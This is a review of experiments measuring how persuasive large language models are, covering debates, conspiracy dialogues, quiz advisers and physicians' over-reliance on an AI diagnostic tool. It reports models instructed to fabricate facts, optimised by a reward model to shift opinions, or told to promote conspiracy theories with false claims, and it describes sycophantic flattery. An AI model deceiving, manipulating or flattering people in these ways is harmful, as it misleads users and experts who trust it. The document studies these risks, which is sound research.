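# How persuasive large language models are, and what that means for the judgment of researchers

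## How is AI persuasiveness measured, and what did the 2024 studies find?

Large language models are AI systems, such as Claude or GPT, that learn from text to write answers and hold conversations. Since 2024, researchers have run controlled experiments to measure how far these models can change people's minds. Most of the experiments asked members of the public about political or factual questions. But scientists use the same models to summarise papers, check arguments and write code, so models that change lay opinion might also mislead experts about their own subject. This possibility matters especially in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, because researchers there could be misled by the same kind of system they study.

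### Persuasion and its neighbours

In these experiments, persuasion means a change in a person's stated belief or attitude caused by a message or conversation. The size of that change is the persuasive effect. The term covers any method, so a model can persuade by presenting sound evidence for a vaccine or by frightening a parent away from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, in which honest arguments lead people to beliefs they authentically endorse, from manipulation, which works without their full awareness or understanding. Researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart in practice, and most experiments measure only how far opinions moved.

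Deception is a narrower term, which *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines as deliberately causing false beliefs. A sales chatbot that follows instructions to cite a made-up clinical trial is deceptive. Accidental errors, such as getting a date wrong, don't count, even though they also leave the reader with a false belief.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. For example, a model might call a user's weak business plan brilliant. This can do harm without changing the user's opinion, since the user already liked the plan. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tried to separate sycophancy from persuasion. It involved 616 people, most of whom spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Opinions moved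 towards whichever side the researchers had told the model to hold, and moved further when that side was the pro-feminist one. Flattery and softened disagreement appeared in nearly every conversation but were not associated with opinion change. This null result is weakened by the small number of non-sycophantic conversations available for comparison.

People can over-rely on AI without being persuaded by it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines over-reliance to include accepting incorrect output and handing over decisions inappropriately. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts a wrong AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. The doctor may have held no opinion beforehand, so a study that looks only for changed opinions would miss the mistake.

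### Rating a belief twice

In almost all persuasion experiments, a participant rates a claim on a numerical scale, reads an argument or talks with a persuader, and then rates the same claim again. The raw shift is the second rating minus the first.

A raw shift is not yet a persuasive effect, because answers move for other reasons. People click carelessly, or guess what the researcher hopes to see. Putting a view into words can harden it. And if researchers recruit only people with extreme opinions, the group will tend to score nearer the middle the second time even if nothing has happened in between, because some of those first answers were extreme by chance. The remedy is a control group that goes through the same two ratings without the persuasion, with chance deciding who lands in which group:

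$$\text{persuasive effect} = \text{shift with persuasion} - \text{shift in the control group}$$

If the persuaded group moves 15 points and the control group 3, the effect is 12.

The control group's task determines what an experiment can show. Some researchers use a control conversation, in which the model talks about an unrelated subject. Frantzi and colleagues instead had their control group record a short statement of their own views, which separates the model's effect from the effect of thinking the matter over aloud. Other researchers use a human persuader in the comparison group, which tests whether the model persuades better than a person rather than whether it persuades anyone at all.

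Units also cause confusion. If someone's belief falls from 80 to 64 on a scale of 0 to 100, it has dropped by 16 percentage points, or 20 per cent of its starting value.

### One written argument

In April 2024 Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, by Esin Durmus and colleagues. The team picked 28 topics on which few people have hardened views, such as online content moderation and ethical guidelines for space exploration, and prepared one supporting and one opposing claim for each, 56 in all. For each claim, three people each wrote an argument of about 250 words, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. Five of Anthropic's Claude models wrote arguments of the same length under four prompts. In the first, the team asked for a compelling case that would win over a sceptic; in the second, for an expert persuader's mix of emotional and logical appeals; and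 in the third, for logical reasoning. In the fourth, they allowed the model to make up facts, statistics and "credible" sources.

The study had 3,832 participants. Each rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and then rated their support again. The team averaged the shifts of three readers for each argument. Human writers were slightly more persuasive than Claude 3 Opus, then the company's most capable model, but the difference was not statistically significant. This doesn't show that the two were equally persuasive, since an experiment can easily miss a small difference. Among both the small and the large models, each newer version persuaded more than the one before.

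Of the prompts compared, the one that allowed invented facts was the most persuasive overall. Reasoning and evidence persuaded people more than emotional and rhetorical language did, and the evidence did not have to be accurate. Durmus and colleagues suggest that people may not always check what they read and may assume it is true.

As a control, participants read arguments by Claude 2 against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. The average shift was close to zero, so readers were not simply clicking a higher number after any argument. But the control does not rule out that some readers wanted to please the researchers, because even they would have an obvious reason not to move on the freezing point of water, and no such reason on the ethics of space exploration. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have reported larger shifts in order to appear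 persuadable. They also note that people who have just given a number tend to stay near it, which could have reduced the shifts. Most readers did not change their rating or raised it by one point.

The human writers had no special training in persuasion, so professionals might have done better. Readers could not reply to the arguments, and the team did not check later whether their changes of opinion lasted or affected what they did. The team also tried using models instead of human readers to score how persuasive the arguments were. Those scores matched human judgments poorly, which is one reason this research still needs thousands of paid participants.

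### A live debate

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people in the United States debate a live opponent online, because someone reading a printed argument cannot object and get a reply. The experiment varied whether the opponent was a human or GPT-4, whether the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and whether the topic was one on which people hold weak, medium or strong opinions. Each of the 12 combinations had 50 debates.

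Participants first rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed with a proposition, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms. The researchers then randomly assigned them a side. Participants had four minutes to open, three to rebut and three to conclude, then rated the proposition again. The researchers flipped the ratings where necessary so that a higher number always meant more agreement with the opponent.

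The best-known figure from this study is 81.2%, and it is easy to misread. It refers to odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Participants who debated GPT-4 armed with their personal data had 81.2% higher odds of ending up in greater agreement with their opponent than participants in ordinary debates between two humans. An increase of 81.2% means an odds ratio of 1.812. For every comparison that the human opponent wins, GPT-4 wins 1.812, so its share of the wins is

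$$\frac{1.812}{1 + 1.812} = \frac{1.812}{2.812} \approx 0.644$$

This matches the figure Salvi and colleagues report. Excluding debates in which the two were equally persuasive, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than its human counterpart 64.4% of the time, compared with 50% for an even match. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 26.0% to 160.7% higher odds, which converts to winning between about 56% and 72% of the time.

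The 81% increase is in the odds of finishing above a given point on the scale, not in how far opinions moved. If 30 in 100 people would finish above that point after debating a human, their odds are 30/70, or about 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 1.812 gives about 0.78, or roughly 44 people in 100. Using a simpler statistical model, the researchers estimated the average advantage at 0.36 points on the five-point scale.

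More than half of that 0.36-point gap comes from people moving away from their human opponents' positions. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reported that, among the first 820 participants, people who debated another human moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent's position, while those who debated GPT-4 with personal data moved 0.14 points towards GPT-4's. The researchers suspect that their set-up contributed to the movement away, because participants wrote out the case for their assigned side before they saw the other one. The experiment had no group that skipped the debate, so it measures GPT-4's persuasiveness only relative to human opponents.

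Without personal data, GPT-4's estimated advantage was much smaller. The odds of greater agreement were 21.9% higher than with a human opponent, or about 55% of the wins by the same calculation. The confidence interval ran from 16.2% lower to 77.3% higher, which is consistent with no advantage. Humans who received personal data did no better than those who didn't.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew the journal article's conclusion that tailoring arguments to the person made GPT-4 more persuasive, after finding a calculation error. Comparing GPT-4 with personal data directly against GPT-4 without it gives a P value of 0.07, not 0.04. A P value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real difference, and researchers conventionally require it to be below 0.05. The advantage over human opponents stands, but it is unclear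 how much of it comes from tailoring and how much from GPT-4's general ability to argue.

The debates were also artificial. Participants argued assigned sides under time limits, and the prompt limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences per stage. About three in four participants who debated GPT-4 correctly guessed that it was an AI. Its advantage when given personal data was no longer statistically significant on the topics where opinions were strongest.

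### A dialogue about a belief people already hold

The first two studies dealt with opinions that participants might have held loosely, or with sides they had been assigned at random. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, September 2024) examined beliefs reputed to resist evidence. Across two experiments, 2,190 Americans described in their own words a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo summarized each theory in one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who rated their theory 50 or higher.

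The model then received the theory, the person's reasons, the rating, and an instruction to argue the person out of the belief. The dialogue had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. People in the control group had an equally long exchange with the model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats.

In the first study, belief fell by 21.4% after the dialogues about the conspiracy and by 1.0% after the control conversations. The difference between the groups was 16.8 percentage points. In the second study, the falls were 19.4% and 2.9%, and the difference was 12.3 points. These results are usually summarized as a drop in belief of about 20%. In the first study, 27.4% of the treatment group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group, so nearly three quarters of the treatment group still leaned towards their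 theory or were undecided.

The study stood out for how long the change lasted. Costello and colleagues contacted participants in the first study again after ten days and two months, and found no significant return towards the old belief. About 14% did not answer, but even if all of them had gone back to their original rating, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

The model's arguments were also largely accurate. In a sample of conversations covering the main types of theory, a professional fact-checker rated 127 of the 128 claims (99.2%) true and the other misleading. This accuracy may be why the dialogues worked, but the study could not test that, because the researchers never asked the model to argue for a falsehood. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did ask a model to do this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, and belief in conspiracies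 rose. In the 2024 study, the model did not significantly reduce belief among participants who named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme, but they made up only 1.2% of cases, too few for a firm conclusion.

Participants knew that they were talking to an AI, and the more they trusted AI, the more their beliefs changed. But *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the method also works when people think the AI is a human, so deference to a machine doesn't fully explain the effect.

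*Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper in 2026. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, written for the journal's publisher, says that the authors applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error added extra rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 the authors updated their archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, but they still show a drop in belief of about 20% that persists after two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and students at Dartmouth College reproduced the result in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

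### Why the results do not line up

The three studies have no common scale, so their results can't be ranked directly. Anthropic averaged shifts on a seven-point scale, Salvi and colleagues compared odds on a five-point scale, and Costello and colleagues measured changes in points on a 100-point scale.

Researchers usually convert effects to standard deviations to compare studies that use different scales, but this doesn't account for differences in comparison groups or starting beliefs. Costello and colleagues report effects of 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations for the conspiracy dialogues. The 0.36-point advantage in the debate study is roughly 0.3 standard deviations, judging by the spread of the raw shifts, so the conspiracy dialogues look about three times as powerful. However, they were compared with small talk about pets and firefighters, while the AI in the debate study was compared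 with a person who was also trying to persuade. The conspiracy believers also all started in the upper half of the scale, so their belief had plenty of room to fall.

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) faced the same difficulty on a larger scale in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*. They included only experiments that compared models directly with human persuaders, which left seven studies with 17,422 participants. The debate experiment is the only one of the three studies above that they included. The average difference between models and humans was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing, but about three quarters of the variation between results was beyond what chance would produce. The type of model, the format and the subject together accounted for most of it, though this explanation is provisional because it rests on only 12 estimates.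 An average of this kind is a poor guide to what a particular model will do in a particular conversation.

None of the three studies tested experts judging their own field, and two avoided anything similar. Anthropic looked for topics on which people had not yet formed firm opinions. Salvi and colleagues dropped propositions that require specialist knowledge or research, including one on whether human activity is the main cause of climate change. The conspiracy believers in the third study come closest to specialists. Costello and colleagues describe committed believers as often quite knowledgeable about their theory, with long lists of evidence, much of it wrong. The dialogues reduced belief even among those who rated the theory as most important to their worldview, though by less (5.8 points).

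The 2024 preprint by Salvi and colleagues contains one hint that knowledge makes people's opinions more stable. Before the debates, a separate panel rated from 1 to 5 how much they knew about each topic. For every extra point of average knowledge, the odds that a debater's rating changed in either direction fell by 72.9%. This compares familiar topics with unfamiliar ones, so it doesn't show whether better-informed people change their ratings less. How much the debaters themselves had thought about a topic beforehand made a much smaller difference, which was not statistically significant.

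## How persuasive are models now, and must their claims be true to persuade?

Each of the 2024 studies tested one model, or a few from the same company, so their results couldn't show whether persuasiveness came from a model's size, training, instructions or information about the person. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues varied all four in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the control group had no persuasive conversation.

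### Training and instructions matter more than size

The researchers measured a model's size by the computation used in pre-training, the first phase, in which it learns from text. Ten times as much computation was associated with 1.59 points more persuasion. Post-training, which later shapes how a model answers, made a larger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believe to be equal in size, differed by 3.50 points in persuasiveness, more than the 3.19 points they would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation.

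The researchers also post-trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Two openly available Llama models shifted opinion by an average of 7.3 points without this method, and it added 2.32 points. Training the same models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations added almost nothing. In a preprint of the study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report that the reward model increased the smaller Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. This increase of about half is consistent with their finding that post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%. Commercial models, which their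 developers had already post-trained heavily, gained only 0.63 points.

The most effective of eight prompts was an instruction to supply facts and evidence. Its effect was 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Prompts to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to use the sympathetic listening that some canvassers practise, did worse than the plain instruction. Giving the model information about the participant added 0.43 points on average, and no more than one point under any method.

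These results change how to interpret the 2024 findings. Anthropic found that each newer Claude model persuaded more than the last, but successive models differ in training as well as size, and Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasion among commercial models. The corrected debate study left open whether personal data helped GPT-4 at all. The *Science* study found a small benefit from tailoring, which its much larger sample made it possible to detect.

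The methods that raised persuasion also tended to lower accuracy. Overall, a fact-checking model rated 81% of the claims accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to focus on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The reward model lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. Both methods made models state more facts, and they may run out of well-supported ones, though the experiments did not test that explanation.

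They tested whether the falsehoods themselves were persuasive. Telling a Llama model to fabricate information did not significantly change how persuasive it was, so inaccuracy appears to be a by-product of persuasion rather than a cause. But the test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The result also fits poorly with Anthropic's 2024 finding that a model wrote its most persuasive essays when it was allowed to invent facts.

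### Models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with expert human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The researchers were from the UK government's AI Security Institute and Oxford University. Both the models and the experts tried to persuade paid online participants, so the study can't show whether experts are harder to persuade.

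In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, without being told whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were more persuasive than every group of humans. All of them were instructed to provide information, the instruction that had worked best in the earlier study.

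| Human persuaders | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals themselves, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude raised donations by 21 pence per person over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised them by about 7 pence.

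Next, the researchers tried to close the gap from both sides. They invited 43 debaters back for eight hours of coaching. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. The AI's lead went from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 6.0 compares debaters with the AI in the same experiment; the 4.6 in the table uses the AI's average across three experiments.)

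The other approach was to hold the AI to human length and speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI averaged 294 words in under a second. With the limits in place, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead. The match was still not perfectly equal, since conversations with the slowed AI averaged 6.4 turns and those with the coached debaters averaged 4.7.

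The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew relatively more. These figures compare the AI with humans, so we can't tell from them how much knowledge reduced the AI's own effect. Knowing more about a policy than most survey participants also falls far short of professional expertise.

Most of the effect wore off within five to ten months of the conversations. In September 2026, 2,782 participants rated the same proposals again. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The donation effect was no longer detectable either. The effect of the 2024 conspiracy dialogues faded much less over two months, perhaps because they supplied specific evidence against a specific belief, while people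 keep hearing arguments about government policy from all sides. No experiment has compared the two directly.

### Why the number of claims seems to matter

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes per conversation. Limiting how much the AI could write removed its lead and cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. If the AI lost its lead because it made fewer claims, two other things should also be true.

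First, the limits should have reduced how informative the AI seemed more than how pleasant it seemed. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much.

Second, persuasion should rise with the number of claims for humans as well as for models. The researchers compared 13 groups, some talking with people and some with AI. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between the groups (R² = 0.89). After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no significant difference between human and AI persuaders. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which is evidence against the idea that length alone persuades people.

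The claims did not have to be accurate to persuade. Counting only the accurate claims predicted persuasion less well (R² = 0.75) than counting all of them, whereas it should have done at least as well if only accurate claims persuaded people. This difference is weak evidence, however, because it rests on only 13 group averages. Participants were also poor at detecting inaccuracy. Their answers about whether the partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of claims that were inaccurate.

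A close correlation does not show that extra claims cause extra persuasion. The limits on the AI changed the speed and length of its replies and the number of claims in them all at once, and long, instant replies may persuade by leaving people less time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt this, because opinions formed with little thought tend to fade quickly, and the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the humans'. Even if claims matter, it is unclear how. Each might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that moves a particular person, or people might take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

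*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) provides better evidence about causes. The researchers repeated their conspiracy dialogues with 2,193 Americans, changing one feature at a time. The dialogues worked about as well when the AI announced that it wanted to change the person's mind, when the researchers called the exchange a debate, and when they told the AI to inform rather than persuade. Only telling it to persuade without facts or reasoned argument substantially reduced the effect. So factual argument causes belief change, at least for conspiracy theories.

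But halving the length of the AI's replies made little difference, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more claims persuade more. A single message written in answer to the person's own reasons was also about as persuasive as a whole dialogue. In the *Science* study, by contrast, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a ready-made 200-word message. People may respond to facts that answer their particular objections, which would explain both results. A model that is given those objections at the start needs few words. Otherwise, it can draw them out in conversation or cover many possible objections at once.

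### Why a meta-analysis found no difference

The 2026 results seem to contradict a December 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, which found models and humans about equally persuasive. Their search for studies ended in May 2025, before the expert experiments began, and many of the studies they found were older still. Five of their 12 estimates were for GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, four for GPT-4, and three for Claude 3.5 or 3.7.

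The formats also differed, since seven of the 12 estimates compared single written messages. If the AI's advantage comes from producing information quickly, it should be smallest in single messages, because a human author who has time to finish one loses nothing by typing slowly. The topics ranged from vaccination to propaganda and quiz questions, and two estimates relied on how effective readers thought a message was rather than on changes in their beliefs. In contrast, the 2026 experiments used newer models in long conversations about policies, with instructions already known to work.

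Hölbling and colleagues' analysis gives this explanation some support. With model and topic held constant, models did better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages, by about half a standard deviation. But the same calculation ranks GPT-3 above GPT-4, which is implausible.

### Is it easier to persuade people of the truth?

The truth advantage is the extra persuasive effect, if any, of arguing for a true conclusion instead of a false one. This is separate from whether the supporting evidence is true, since a model can cite a false statistic for a true conclusion or true facts for a false one.

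Quiz questions make it easy to measure whether claims must be true to persuade. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people, some to take a ten-question quiz and others to act as persuaders. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a paid human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or a wrong one.

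Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. Most of that gap comes from what people already knew. Those who worked alone got 70.2% right. Compared with them, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one.

Whether this leaves any truth advantage depends on how it is measured. In percentage points, Claude did slightly more harm than good. But people working alone got 70.2% of answers right, so only 29.8% could be corrected. On net, Claude corrected about 41% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 22% of the right ones. Liu and colleagues warn that the high starting score leaves less room for improvement. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 raised accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 17.5 when it argued for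 wrong ones. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found a truth advantage on a set of reasoning questions only when people were already very confident.

The quiz takers grew warier. Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while its success in arguing for right answers stayed roughly the same.

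In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, so that belief started near the middle of the scale and had similar room to rise or fall. About nine in ten of the theories were false. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when told to argue for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 when told to argue against it. The difference in size between the two shifts was not statistically significant, and ordinary GPT-4o gave similar results. The study had no control group, so it could not separate the effect of the arguments from other changes in belief, but earlier control conversations had moved conspiracy beliefs very little.

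Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative than the arguments against it. But truth did have an advantage in two results. With the unrestricted model, 16% of participants shifted by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. In a later experiment, arguing against a theory greatly reduced people's willingness to share posts supporting it, while arguing for it increased that willingness only slightly, if at all.

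That later experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the conspiracies by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. Models that made a larger share of false claims were not necessarily more persuasive. About 41% of Claude's claims for the conspiracies were false, compared with about 89% of Gemini's. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and often argued against them, so belief fell by 14.0 points.

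Costello and colleagues also told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its effect in favour of conspiracies fell by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, while its effect against them stayed at about 11. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model switched to arguing against the theory. When it kept arguing for the theory, it still persuaded people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Checking each claim in such an argument may therefore reveal no errors.

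The false beliefs were easy to correct. After a second conversation, in which an AI rebutted the false claims from the first, belief among participants who had talked with the unrestricted model was 5.8 points lower than at the start. However, the correction came immediately, and the researchers told participants that the first AI had misled them.

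## Do expertise and feedback protect people from wrong AI advice?

Outside experiments, users rarely hear from anyone else that an AI has misled them. They have to catch bad advice themselves, using their knowledge of the subject or their experience of the model's past mistakes.

### Learning from a model's mistakes

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on how well people learn from a model's record. They used two-choice questions on science, logic and probability, such as whether a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. Students in a trial run got only 47% right, about what they would get by guessing.

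Participants answered 30 questions, rated their confidence in each answer, and then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the adviser built a record by being right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. The adviser in the first three experiments was GPT-4.5, which the researchers told to be as persuasive as possible and allowed to make things up. Participants knew only that it might not always be correct.

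In Experiment 1, 123 psychology undergraduates saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the final trials, they switched to the adviser's answer 95% of the time when the adviser had always been right, 80% when it had been right half the time, and still 61% when it had always been wrong. But the students' average confidence on the final question was only 21%, so many might have switched without any persuasion. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have. In Experiment 2, another 128 students had the same conversations without feedback, and they switched about 90% of the time with all three advisers.

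Experiment 3 was a harder test for the adviser. The final question was the one that each of the 420 students had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Chance decided who received feedback. Among students who talked with the adviser, these shares gave up their correct answer:

| Adviser's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
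|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the students did not learn which adviser to trust, and the difference between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant. With feedback they did learn, but after they saw the adviser get four answers right, it persuaded 67% of them to give up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Feedback had taught them how often the adviser was right, which did not help them notice when it was wrong. Feedback therefore protects people best from a model that is often wrong, and may leave them more vulnerable to the errors of one that is usually right.

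People also start out trusting AI advice. For Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online and gave them either GPT-5 or another participant as an adviser, always with feedback. The first time participants disagreed with their adviser, they followed the AI 83% of the time and the human 50% of the time. By the final trial, the rate for the AI was 90% if it had always been right and 55% if it had been wrong half the time. If trust begins high and falls only when people see errors, users who never learn the right answer have little reason to lower it.

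The students without feedback could still partly distinguish true claims from false ones. In the early conversations of Experiment 3, the AI persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for a true answer and 48% of the time when it argued for a false one. Yet those who had resisted false claims kept trusting the adviser that made them. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Even in Experiment 1, where feedback exposed the adviser's errors, students could not tell whether it was mistaken or had been instructed to mislead them, and they rated the two explanations about equally likely.

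People who scored higher on "need for cognition", a liking for effortful thinking, were somewhat harder to persuade. The adviser's success rate was about 4 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in that score. Students who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability got more questions right at the start but were no harder to persuade. However, only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so this result provides little evidence about specialists.

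People were harder to mislead when they were both right and confident. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that the AI could talk people out of a correct answer 82% of the time if they were 50% confident in it, and 60% of the time if they were 90% confident. In the extreme case of indisputable facts, like those in Anthropic's control, readers barely changed their views. But confidence alone is a poor guide to whether an answer is right, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

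The participants earned nothing for correct answers, and people with more at stake might check more carefully. But the feedback was immediate and always reliable, which is rare outside a laboratory. A researcher who rates an AI-written research idea may wait months to find out whether it works.

### Doctors with an AI assistant

Studies of doctors come closer to measuring experts' resistance to wrong AI advice than the evidence from students and from people who knew an issue. The students rated their own expertise, which is a weak substitute for professional training. AI had a smaller lead over human persuaders among people who knew an issue, but that doesn't measure how well experts resist AI.

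Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians from 21 countries, 20 of whom had finished their specialist training at least ten years earlier. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After each answer, the physician saw an AI tool's answer and the passages it cited from medical guidelines and a textbook. The physician judged whether each passage supported the tool's answer, then kept or changed their own. Nobody told the physicians when the tool was wrong.

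Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones, which accounts for the whole gain:

$$\frac{110 - 23}{736} = \frac{87}{736} \approx 0.118, \text{ or } 11.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

The risk shows up in the 48 decisions where the physician began with the right answer and the tool chose a wrong one. When none of the cited passages seemed to support the tool, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one passage did seem to support it, they kept it in only 8 of 23. (These cases account for 17 of the 23 lost answers. The other six must come from questions where the tool was right and the physician changed a correct answer anyway.)

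A passage can seem to support a wrong answer if it discusses the right disease or drug but lacks the fact that settles the question. Still, the physicians had reason to rely on citations, because the tool was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting passage and on 65.8% of the others. When physicians had started with a wrong answer and the tool was right, they corrected themselves in 93 of 121 cases with apparent support and 17 of 50 without it. Apparent support also accompanied 15 losses to wrong advice. A doctor who stopped trusting citations would avoid some of those losses but might miss many more corrections.

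The figure of 8 in 23 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 53%. It is also only an association, because Chanda and colleagues did not randomize which answers had convincing citations. Physicians rated the passages after seeing the tool's choice, so those who already found the choice plausible may have read the passages more generously. The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, and a second look alone might have raised accuracy somewhat.

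Chanda and colleagues did not tell the tool to persuade anyone. It gave the letter of an answer and a list of passages, with no argument of its own. The study therefore measures over-reliance rather than persuasion, and a model that also argued for its wrong answers might do more harm.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) studied how explanations affected 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, reported the results in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, its account of the version *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Explanations written by a language model improved lay people's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation.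 Medical students, who had studied the subject but seen far fewer patients, followed wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

This is the clearest evidence that expertise protects people, but physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. Deciding first does not guarantee protection, since Chanda's physicians had all committed to an answer before they saw the tool's.

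### When researchers plant the errors

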